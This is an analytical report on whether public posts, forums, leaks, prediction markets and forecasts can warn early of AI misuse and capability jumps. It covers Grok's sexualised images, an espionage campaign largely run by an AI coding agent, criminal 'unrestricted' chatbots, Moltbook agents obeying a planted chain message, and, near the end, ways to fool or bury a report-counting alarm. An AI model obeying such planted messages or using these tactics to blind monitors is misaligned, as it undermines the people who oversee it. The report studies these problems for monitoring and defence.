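The last two hourly figures are the totals divided by the hours in each period. The three January estimates differ by less than a factor of two, which is close given how different their definitions are. Sampling error explains very little of the difference, since CCDH's random sample of 20,000 images fixes its share to within 0.7 percentage points. CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less certain. It is based on 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age could add further error.

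Copyleaks' figure is more than a hundred times lower than Oh's. Much of the difference is real growth, because Grok went from producing about 1,400 images an hour before Musk's posts to about 20,000 afterwards. Copyleaks' count was nearly useless for measuring the scale of the misuse, but it was enough to show that the misuse was happening, and it came three weeks before the estimates in the millions.

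Evidence also disappears with delay. Most of the requests Reuters counted were gone from X within 90 minutes. Fontana and colleagues had a similar problem when they sampled two million public conversations with Grok between February 19 and March 27, 2026. Grok had made images in 51,477 of the conversations, but the researchers could no longer retrieve the images from 1,436 of those. A language model flagged 2,643 of the rest as containing sexualised images of real people made without consent, and human checks lowered the estimate to about 1,500, or 3%. If all the conversations with missing images had also contained such images, the share would be 5.7%.

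That 3% can't be compared with CCDH's 65% to show how far the abuse had fallen, because Fontana and colleagues looked for explicit requests and CCDH counted anyone in swimwear. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) offers a better comparison. The share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half in its first sample to below 10% for January 13–14. But Grok's separate app and website, which people used in private, still produced far more explicit pictures than its account on X did. Monitoring only X would have recorded a steep drop in abuse there, but it couldn't have shown how much had stopped and how much had moved out of public view.

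### An espionage campaign that only the AI company saw

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes misuse that was private from the start. A group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic believes with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each attack.

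Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned accounts and notified affected organisations and the authorities. It told the public on November 13, about two months after it first detected the activity.

There is no evidence that posts by forum users, victims or researchers exposed the campaign earlier, but nobody appears to have published a search for such posts. Anthropic's announcement doesn't name any victims, so outsiders can't use it to find and check their statements. Even a target that noticed the intrusion would have struggled to see Claude's part in it. Its logs might have shown requests arriving faster than any person could send them, but ordinary attack software also sends requests that fast.

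The public account of the campaign therefore depends on Anthropic. A day after publishing it, the company corrected the attack's peak speed from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second. There was no independent public record to check either figure against.

The case fits the earlier prediction that public text would rarely be the first source on covert misuse, but supports it only weakly, because a company's report can contain only what the company found. The same limit applies to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations that its own team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. Anthropic also acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude. If attackers run an openly available model on their own computers, no AI company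 receives the prompts, and the first person who could notice is somebody at the target.

### What criminals write on forums

Many criminals have to advertise, recruit and ask for help, and some do so on forums that researchers can read. From early 2023, sellers offered chatbots with the safety restrictions removed, and WormGPT became the best known. The press began covering it that July. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) cites a July 17 article with a headline about criminals using WormGPT "to Launch Email Attacks".

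Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked for signs that such tools worked. They selected 97,895 AI-related threads, dated November 2022 to December 2025, from a collection of more than 100 million posts. Two researchers analysed about 3,200 of the threads, and one also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

They found many requests for free access, a lot of speculation and no significant evidence that beginners had used the tools successfully. People who tried them often complained that the code didn't work without expert help. The apparent developers of one product eventually conceded that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT, and that anyone could get equal or better results with well-known tricks. They blamed the media for the product's reputation. Security companies had also promoted the threat in their marketing.

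Some of the products did work. Hughes and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Lin and colleagues gained access to services of this kind and got them to produce malicious code and phishing messages. The 212 services they examined relied on only eight underlying ones, so an analyst who counted advertisements would have overestimated the number of separate tools by a factor of about 26.

Monitoring forums in early 2023 could have given warning of criminal chatbots months before newspapers did, but the expected wave of newly capable beginners didn't follow. Criminals got more out of mainstream AI products, mainly for spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, where they had already automated much of the work. Interest in the criminal chatbots declined from early 2024.

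The amount of discussion is also a poor guide to how much people use a tool. Threads about using AI to write articles automatically peaked early and then steadily declined. Hughes and colleagues think this may be a sign of success, since people stop asking for advice once a method works. If they are right, a monitor would have seen the most discussion when hardly anyone used the tool well, and less as its use became routine.

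In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between talking and doing on Dread, a large forum reachable only through the anonymity network Tor. They searched 373,024 posts and comments written between February 2018 and January 2026 in nine fraud-related communities. Only 1,102, or 0.3%, mentioned AI, and WormGPT and its imitators accounted for 109 matches. Mentions of AI became about twenty times as frequent after ChatGPT's release.

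Most of this talk, 62%, took place in the hacking community, where people discuss tools. The community devoted to attacking banks mentioned AI three times, first in May 2024, and the one for money laundering five times, first in February 2025. At the forum's average rate, they would have had about 19 and 33 mentions, respectively. These mentions are too few to show when each community took up AI, so they can't establish that AI spread from people who build tools to people who use them, with a delay of a year or more that could serve as a warning. Sundriyal and colleagues also suspect that much of the business in such communities happens in private messages.

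Victims' complaints suggest much wider use. Sundriyal and colleagues cite FBI figures showing more than 22,000 complaints about fraud involving AI in 2025, with losses of over $893 million. Some victims will have wrongly suspected AI, and others will have missed it. Still, the FBI received about twenty times as many complaints in one year as there were mentions of AI in Dread's fraud communities in eight years. Neither forum study compared dated posts with such a record, so nobody has shown that criminals' posts about AI come before measured use.

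One advertisement does look like an early sign in hindsight. In the second quarter of 2023, more than two years before the flood of images on X, a forum user offered to make nude pictures of any girl for a dollar each. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the price of such services, because a higher price would indicate that AI companies' safeguards were making the pictures harder to produce. The price could also have shown that demand existed, but it couldn't have predicted when a large platform would offer something similar at the press of a button.

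Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI had transformed hacking, sellers would be offering guides and services based on it, as they did with earlier innovations. This argument is persuasive for methods that people can sell, but it doesn't apply to groups with no reason to share theirs, and the study doesn't cover state-backed attackers. The threads in the study include some from autumn 2025, when Anthropic was investigating the espionage campaign, yet they contain almost no discussion of using agents to run the logistics of cybercrime.

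The study also shows how an automatic filter can mislead a monitoring team. Hughes and colleagues used a language model to find threads about coding with AI. About 80% of the 2,603 threads it selected were relevant, but they gave a "wholly misleading" picture of the forums because the model searched only for what the researchers had thought to ask for. The random samples included other uses of AI, which were far more common.

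### The attacks of autumn 2026

A year after the espionage campaign, authorities in three countries reported far more widespread AI-assisted attacks. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (December 2026). The British statement came roughly two to three months after the rise began, and the FBI warning came at least five weeks after the campaigns began, so there was time for an earlier public warning.

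The best figures come from Japan, where the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October. In spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). The daily rate rose nearly eightfold, from under 7 to 52. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count doesn't separate them from the rest, and a single break-in at a shared supplier can lead to many reports.

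There is no evidence so far that forums, victims' posts or researchers' posts revealed this rise before the authorities did, but nobody seems to have looked for it here either. Hughes and colleagues extended their data to July 10, 2026, and Sundriyal and colleagues stopped in January, so both studies end before September. In the first half of 2026, Hughes and colleagues saw many forum users adopt Claude, mostly for ordinary programming, and some discussion of using agents for dull administrative work. They concluded that there was still no evidence of major disruption in hacking. That may have been correct in July, but it was no warning of what the British agency would report for the autumn.

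Victims' posts might have shown the increase better, though not its cause. If only 2% of the Japanese breaches had led to a public post by the company or its customers, there would have been about one post a week at the spring rate and about seven a week in October, enough to stand out within a week or two. But the British agency said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, not novel, and a company announcing the theft of a customer list uses the same words whether a person or an AI agent stole it.

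The agency also said that attackers were using cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. Hughes and colleagues found forum threads about resold access within months of ChatGPT's release, and in 2026 they saw a notable increase in scams offering fake access to Claude. The trade had gone on for more than three years, so nobody could have predicted September's surge in attacks from its existence alone. A sudden jump in sales that summer might have been a warning, but nobody has published sales figures.

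## Can public discussion foretell a jump in AI capability?

Unlike people who misuse AI, who often hide what they do, AI companies advertise what their models can do. Public discussion can therefore give early warning of a capability jump only if information reaches outsiders before the launch, or if some outsiders understand the launch sooner than everyone else. Seven kinds of signal could provide this warning.

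| Signal | What outsiders can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Technical papers | Which methods might work on a larger scale | Most promising methods lead to no jump |
| Anonymous models on comparison sites | That a strong unreleased model exists | People guess the wrong company |
| Leaks | How the company itself describes the model | The description may be marketing |
| Staff hints | That something is coming | Vague hints fit almost any outcome |
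| Users' impressions | Whether a model helps with real work | They come after release, and users influence each other |
| Prediction markets | What people with money at stake expect | Many bets concern release dates, not abilities |
| Forecasting sites | How likely careful forecasters think an event is | Somebody has to ask the right question first |

On Chatbot Arena, a site then run by the research group LMSYS, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Willison (2024) quotes a policy that let AI companies test unreleased models there without using the models' real names. In late April 2024, users noticed a strong new model called gpt2-chatbot and suspected that it came from OpenAI. An error message then exposed details of OpenAI's own servers, as Willison reported on May 8 in *gpt2-chatbot confirmed as OpenAI*. On May 13, OpenAI launched GPT-4o, which it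 had tested under a variant of that name. Outsiders therefore had proof that OpenAI had a new model five days before the launch, but the proof showed only that the model existed.

### What was public 30 days before three jumps

For a fairer test, this section considers only what anyone could have read at least 30 days before each event, because almost any jump seems to have had warning signs in hindsight.

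The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model on December 26, 2024, and R1, which reasons at length before it answers, on January 20, 2025. More than thirty days before V3, on November 20, DeepSeek had put R1-Lite-Preview online for anyone to use. Its scores on some mathematics tests were close to those of OpenAI's o1-preview, and DeepSeek had promised to publish a full version. Papers from earlier in 2024 described the economical design behind V3 and the training method behind R1. An attentive reader could have expected a strong, cheap model from DeepSeek but would not have known when it would arrive or how good it would be.

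Investors reacted later. On January 27, 2025, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17%, erasing almost $600 billion of its market value. Baptista (2026) recalls for Reuters that the two models made investors question whether American companies needed to spend billions on computing power. But DeepSeek had published the most striking figure, about $5.6 million for V3's final training run, in its own report 32 days earlier. The figure left out earlier research and experiments, so it was easy to misread. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, had called it "a joke of a budget" on X on the day of the release, so people who followed AI researchers there had the relevant facts a month before the market moved.

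The second case is the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), that score was about 5% at the test's launch in July 2025 and 97.6% in September 2026, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Scores rose steadily in between. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports 13% for GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives 19% for Gemini 3 Pro, released that November. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. On a revised version of the test, GPT-5.5 scored about 75% and Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

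Whether this was a jump depends on the trend used for comparison. Between July and November 2025, the best score rose by 14 points, or 3.5 a month. A straight line through those two scores predicts 54% for September 2026, 44 points too low. But test scores can't rise in a straight line forever. They often follow an S-shaped curve, slow at both ends, which the logit (the logarithm of the odds) turns into a straight line:

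logit(0.05) = −2.94 and logit(0.19) = −1.45

That is a gain of 0.37 a month. Ten more months at this rate would bring the logit to 2.29, which corresponds to a score of 91%, or about 37 of the revised test's 41 unpublished problems. Astra answered 40 correctly, only about three more than expected on this trend.

A curve chosen in hindsight from two scores is much weaker evidence than a forecast published in November 2025 would have been. The test also changed. From November 13, 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), which probably steepened the early trend. On June 12, 2026, it corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, so 19 of the original 50 had been faulty. If no model could get credit for a faulty problem, and all 19 were among the 48 unpublished ones, GPT-5.4 Pro solved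 18 of only 29 sound problems. Its score would then have been 62% instead of 38%, and part of the later rise would have come from repairing the test.

Results from repeated attempts may hint at a capability jump earlier than single-run scores do. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* counted the problems in the easier tiers that at least one model had solved in at least one of many runs. The total was 57%, well above what one model managed in one run. A few months later, GPT-5.4 Pro by itself solved 50% of the problems in those tiers. New models may soon solve reliably the problems that earlier models solved only occasionally. However, 57% would have been a poor upper limit on later scores, since Fable 5 scored 87% on the revised version by mid-2026.

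The third case came with hardly any warning. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether their solutions can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that they can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), training of the model that found the proof began on August 28, so the model didn't exist thirty days before the announcement.

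Outsiders did have general reasons to expect progress. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model had solved a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used one of the company's models to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Mathematicians were also using AI far more. The share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged AI rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. But Epoch AI published that count ten days after the proof, and a measure of how widely mathematicians used AI couldn't show what an unreleased model would do.

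More specific evidence pointed the other way. On September 1, 2026, Epoch AI announced *FrontierMath Erdős*, a test of 68 open problems. Astra, the strongest of the five systems tested, solved two of them (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem, according to Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI put the cost of the Navier–Stokes proof in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Even $1 million is more than 3,000 times the test's budget for one problem. The low score was correct for $300, but it was weak evidence of what a stronger model and roughly 10,000 agents working together could do.

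Even the experts closest to the problem didn't expect the result. Diego Córdoba, who had developed the underlying approach with Luis Martínez-Zoroa, told Scientific American that a solution would be "a big surprise for us". The closest thing to a public warning was an announcement by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University that he and Alpöge had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. He made it 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, according to Quanta Magazine.

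### Eight claims and what came of them

Starting from jumps hides false alarms, so the test also has to run forwards from claims that attracted attention at the time.

On November 22, 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Reuters reported that staff had warned the board in a letter about a discovery that could threaten humanity. Some at the company connected the discovery with a project called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems. The Verge's source denied that the board had received such a letter. In July 2024, Reuters reported that Q* had become a reasoning project called Strawberry, and in August Altman posted a photograph of strawberries. OpenAI released the project's first result, o1-preview, in September. The 2023 report was right about a new approach to reasoning, almost ten months early. The warning of danger to humanity was wrong, at least for those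 months, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell which part was right.

In September 2024, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer presented Reflection 70B as the best open model in the world. The model's weights were public, so others could test it. They failed within days to reproduce the scores he had reported, and he apologised.

Outsiders corrected another claim just as quickly in October 2025, after Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers, which was useful but much less impressive. Weil deleted the post. But AI solved open Erdős problems within months, so anyone who took the mistake as a sign that such results were far off was also wrong.

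More people were wrong about Hunter Alpha, which appeared without a developer's name on March 11, 2026, on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many models. It described itself as a Chinese model with training data up to May 2025, according to Reuters' *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing*, and many people took it for DeepSeek's long-awaited V4. A week later, Baptista reported that it belonged to Xiaomi, a maker of phones and cars. The analyst Umur Ozkul had publicly doubted the DeepSeek theory, according to Ground News' *Mystery AI ‘Hunter Alpha’ Sparks Speculation of Secret DeepSeek Launch*. A model's description of itself is weak evidence of who made it, whereas the error message in the GPT-4o case came from the company's own servers. Users who said that Hunter Alpha was unusually capable had some basis for saying so, because Xiaomi's test scores approached those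 of leading American models.

Eight days after that, a leak revealed much more. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that Anthropic had left a draft blog post about a model called Claude Mythos, along with other unpublished material, in a publicly searchable data store. The company then told Fortune (2026) that Mythos was "a step change" and the most capable model it had built. The leak made Anthropic speak sooner than it had planned, but it gave almost no lead time as defined here, because the company made its official statement the same day journalists asked about the model. The statement confirmed that Mythos existed, but both descriptions of its abilities came from Anthropic.

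| Claim | What followed | Correct as stated? |
|---|---|---|
| Q* is a dangerous breakthrough (November 2023) | A reasoning model after almost ten months | Partly |
| gpt2-chatbot is OpenAI's (April 2024) | GPT-4o, about two weeks later | Yes |
| Reflection 70B is the best open model (September 2024) | Others couldn't reproduce the scores | No |
| GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems (October 2025) | The solutions were already in print | No |
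| Hunter Alpha is DeepSeek V4 (March 2026) | Xiaomi had made it | No |
| Anthropic has a far stronger model (March 2026) | Anthropic confirmed it the same day | Yes |
| OpenAI's logs mention GPT-5.6 (June 2026) | OpenAI released a model with that name | Yes |
| Two Millennium Prize problems are solved (September 1, 2026) | The work behind the rumour concerned a related problem | No |

Three of the eight claims were correct, but two of those revealed only that a company had a new model. The third, the Mythos leak, was about a large rise in ability. These are famous cases chosen by hand, so three in eight isn't an estimate of precision. The true share of correct claims is probably lower, because people forget most rumours that come to nothing.

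The claims that would give the longest warning are often the hardest to check. Outsiders settled the claims about Reflection 70B and the Erdős problems within days because the weights and the old papers were public, but they couldn't settle the claim about Q* for months because only OpenAI had the model.

OpenAI writes that the September 1 rumour that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, together with its new model's performance, inspired it to try all those still open. It later realised that the rumour concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI learned of their progress and adopted their method, while OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work. On either account, a false report of a solution helped bring about a real one within days, so an observer who scored the rumour a week later might have called it a successful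 prediction.

### Bets by people who already know

On a prediction market such as Polymarket, people buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 85 cents means that buyers as a group treat the event as about 85% likely. In June 2026, a post by gpt ai clips, *GPT-5.6 Reportedly Spotted in OpenAI Codex Logs*, put the odds of a public release by June 30 above 85%. A market price can reflect leaks, rumours, ordinary guesses and insider knowledge.

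OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The report also describes 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts around events such as the releases of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. Ground News' *OpenAI Fires Employee for Insider Trading on Prediction Markets* reports that 13 new accounts bet $309,486 on the launch of OpenAI's browser in the 40 hours before the launch.

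The best-documented prosecution is of a Google engineer. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* (May 2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that the engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, risked about $2.75 million between October and December 2025 and made about $1.2 million using confidential data. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) identifies the data as Google's unpublished list of the year's top searches, which has nothing to do with AI capability. But according to Dubach's *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*, the same account had also won over $150,000 betting on when Google would launch Gemini 3.0. The prosecutors' announcement doesn't mention that bet, which could also have been a good guess.

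Polymarket records trades on a public blockchain, so anyone can see a suspicious bet as soon as it is placed, but recognising it in time is much harder. Suppose a contract rises from 20 to 80 cents before an announcement and then pays $1, so that three-quarters of its 80-cent rise came before the news. Insider trading could explain this, but so could careful outsiders reading public clues. Anyone who searches afterwards for new accounts that won large bets will also find some that were merely lucky, and will overlook similar accounts that lost.

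Nechepurenko's *ForesightFlow* (2026) proposes a score for such leakage, but describes a substantial gap between identifying informed trades afterwards and detecting them live. A follow-up test, *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026), tried to apply an extended version of the score to 18 markets on the US-Iran conflict, but only one had all the data the method needed. If analysts can't reconstruct most of these cases months later, they are unlikely to recognise them while a bet is still open.

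Prediction market platforms have courted insiders, arguing that their bets provide a "signal", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. The argument has some force because prices become more accurate when informed people trade. But employers and prosecutors now punish the practice, and the more they deter it, the less private knowledge will reach the public this way. The known AI bets also concern when a product will appear, and knowing GPT-5's launch date doesn't reveal how good the model is.

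### What the forecasting contests measure

Organised forecasting is the more transparent rival, because forecasters commit to a probability in advance and the organisers score every answer, including the wrong ones. The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is

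100 × ln(*b*/*h*),

where *b* is the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened and *h* is the humans' probability. A score of 0 means a tie. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages for six seasons.

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
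| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. At −0.26, the difference is about 0.3%. Wilson reports a *p*-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, which implies a standard error of roughly 3 points. The result is therefore compatible with a lead of about 6 points for either side, but not with the 2025 gap. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

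Other contests had similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concluded that AI models had probably matched superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier contests. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows that a bot led the summer's Metaculus Cup on August 20, and AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reports that AI systems finished first and second. De Neufville works with a company that builds such bots, but had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. That was probably true at the time, but even a specialist in forecasting hadn't foreseen how quickly it would change.

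These results show that software can turn scattered public information into probabilities about as well as skilled people, and can do it for hundreds of questions at once. Using more sources seems to help. Winning bots used about 1.7 research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for the others, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), though developers who add sources may also build better bots in other ways.

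The contests say much less about rare jumps. Suppose each question concerns a jump with a true chance *q* of 2%, and a careless forecaster always answers *p* = 0.5%. Compared with a forecaster who answers 2%, the careless one loses on average

100 × [*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))] = 1.3 points per question.

That is less than half the standard error of the summer comparison, even though the careless forecaster underestimates every jump by a factor of four. Most of the time no jump happens and the careless forecast scores slightly better, so detecting the mistake with reasonable confidence would take more than 900 such questions, and AI has produced far fewer jumps than that.

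Forecasters have missed important jumps in AI capability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Both groups expected much slower progress in mathematics than AI companies achieved, although one miss doesn't prove that a forecast of 2.3% was unreasonable.

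Benchmark trends did better for FrontierMath. The public score was already 88% a month before Astra's record, so people could expect a score above 90% without relying on rumours. Trends are less useful when test results disagree. OpenAI announced 99.9% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, while the organisation that runs the test measured 63%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. On a cybersecurity test, Astra's score fell from 100% to 39% after the test was rebuilt without previously known vulnerabilities. Users' impressions can help here, because people quickly find out whether a record score makes any difference to their own work, but those impressions come only after the model is available.

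### Abilities that only the company has seen

Discussion, trends and forecasts mostly draw on released models. In mid-September 2026, Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 164 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. Those small differences gave no sign of a jump. But OpenAI described the unreleased model behind the Navier–Stokes proof as "significantly more capable" than Astra, and outside indexes could not include it.

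OpenAI's staff had early warning because the new model was setting records on internal tests before they gave it the Millennium problems. The public heard about the proof because OpenAI decided to publish it, three days after the agents found it and 11 days after the training run began. If OpenAI had kept the result private until the model's release, outsiders would have kept estimating the state of AI mathematics from Astra's two solved problems out of 68.

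This kind of knowledge can leak through an unsecured data store, as happened at Anthropic, or through an employee's bet. Early customers can also see what a model does, and some were already testing Mythos when Anthropic's leak occurred. None of these routes is dependable, and a company that wants to keep a model secret will try to close all of them.

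## How can these signals be manipulated?

Once people know that a government institute or an investor reads public posts for warnings, they can invent evidence, make a little of it look like a lot, or bury what others have posted. People with something to hide can also avoid leaving evidence.

### Inventing evidence

In late January 2026, Moltbook opened as a forum where only AI agents could post. Within days, agents appeared to have founded a religion and denounced humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", so at least some readers took the posts for a sign of a capability jump.

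Andrej Karpathy shared a Moltbook post that asked for private spaces where humans couldn't watch. *MIT Technology Review* later found that a person pretending to be a bot had written it, according to Business Today's *Moltbook wasn't AI talking to itself* (2026). A researcher also traced two of the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private channels to people marketing AI messaging apps, and found that the third showed a post that didn't exist (Kahn, *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, 2026).

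Posing as an agent on Moltbook was easy. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz, describes a database that let anyone take over any account until Wiz alerted the site on January 31. The site claimed 1.5 million agents, but they belonged to about 17,000 people. Anyone could post as an agent by sending a simple web request, and Wiz's researchers were able to rewrite a live post. A post's presence on the site therefore didn't prove that an agent had written it. Marketers gained free publicity, and speculators had a motive too. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) mentions a joke cryptocurrency that rose 1,800% during the excitement.

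A 2013 hoax shows how quickly people act on an invented report. At 1:07 pm on April 23, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report falsely that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. Share prices fell about 1% within minutes, and KQED (2013) cites a Reuters estimate that this briefly wiped $136.5 billion off the S&P 500. AP staff disclosed the hack within ten minutes, and Twitter suspended the account after 15 minutes and about 4,000 reposts, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). Prices soon recovered. Gambini (2015), in *With one false tweet, Hack Crash led to real panic*, quotes media researcher Tero Karppi, who warns about computer systems that act on tweets faster than people can respond.

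On May 22, 2023, a picture of smoke beside the Pentagon, probably made with AI, had a smaller effect. The S&P 500 dipped 0.3%, according to Dumas Clarion's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly sends jitters through stock market*. Newser's *No, the Pentagon Didn't Blow Up Monday* (2023) links the scare to a post by OSINTdefender, an account that calls itself an "open source intelligence monitor". People who watch for warnings can therefore spread a hoax. AFP traced the picture to an account that promoted the QAnon conspiracy theory but couldn't identify the original source, according to The New Arab's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral*. Anyone who knew about either hoax beforehand could have profited by betting on a fall in share prices.

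In both cases, the news was missing from a second source that should have had it. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* points out that the White House story never appeared on AP's own news wire. Nick Waters of Bellingcat, a group that investigates events from public sources, noticed that nobody else had posted pictures or eyewitness accounts of the Pentagon explosion, according to Michigan Public's *Fake viral images of an explosion at the Pentagon* (2023). Local officials denied the explosion within 20 minutes, Kertscher reports for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

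Looking for a second source is the best defence against a made-up report of an event that many people would have seen. It is less useful when only one user saw an AI agent's mistake. An AI company's denial is also weaker evidence than a fire department's denial of a fire, because the company has a reason to deny a real failure.

### Amplifying it

A few people can pose as many witnesses. Four accounts on Moltbook wrote 131,399 comments, nearly all on a single day. These made up about 32% of the comments Li had collected by early February. When several of the four accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that one person ran all four, although their varied wording could also mean there were several operators. The accounts usually commented within minutes of a new post, which made them more visible, perhaps intentionally.

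*Mind Viruses* (2026) describes a chain message on Moltbook with a request for agents to post in one forum and copy the request into all their future posts. Seven accounts that posted in sync produced most of the copies. A few other agents obeyed, but the copying stopped when the seven accounts stopped. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), the busiest author made 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes. Both studies concern Moltbook, where everyone expects automation. People who run AI accounts on X or Reddit have more reason to vary the timing of posts and make the accounts look like ordinary users, so those accounts are probably harder to find.

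Timing can still expose careless operators. Most Moltbook agents ran on OpenClaw, which wakes them at set intervals, usually of four hours or more. Li therefore calculated each account's *coefficient of variation*:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

An agent that posts every four hours has a CoV near 0. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classified the 15.3% with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with a CoV above 1 as influenced by people. None of six viral topics, including the religion and the hostility to humans, began with an account that was clearly autonomous by this measure.

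The method probably overstates human involvement, because the site was offline for about 68 hours by Li's timestamps, from January 31 to February 3. Suppose an agent posts every four hours, 20 times before the outage and 20 times after. The long gap raises its CoV to about 1.8, so the method would classify the agent as human-influenced unless the calculation excluded the outage. In the days after the restart, 47.9% of active accounts looked autonomous. Li also had no accounts with known operators on which to test the method. The evidence about individual posts, such as the one Karpathy shared, is much stronger than these percentages.

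Amplification is especially effective against an alarm that counts reports. Suppose credible reports of agents deleting data average two a day and arrive independently of one another. The number on any given day then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly *k* reports is

P(*k*) = *λ*ᵏ · exp(−*λ*) / *k*!

where *λ* is the average. With *λ* = 2, the probability of eight or more is 0.11%, so an alarm set at eight rings by chance about once in 900 days. That sounds safe, but on an ordinary day with two real reports, six fabricated ones set it off. Someone who posts six fakes without knowing how many real reports will arrive succeeds on 59% of days, and eight fakes always work.

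If the true average rises to ten, perhaps only because more people use agents, the same alarm goes off on 78% of days. Operators who don't update the average will soon learn to ignore the alarm.

### Burying it

If the operators keep updating the average, a manipulator can also raise it to make real failures harder to detect. Suppose someone posts about eight fake reports a day for months, which raises the average from two a day to ten. To keep false alarms rare, the operators have to raise the alarm threshold to 22. A real failure that adds eight reports a day would have set off the original alarm on 78% of days, but it sets off the new one on only 20%.

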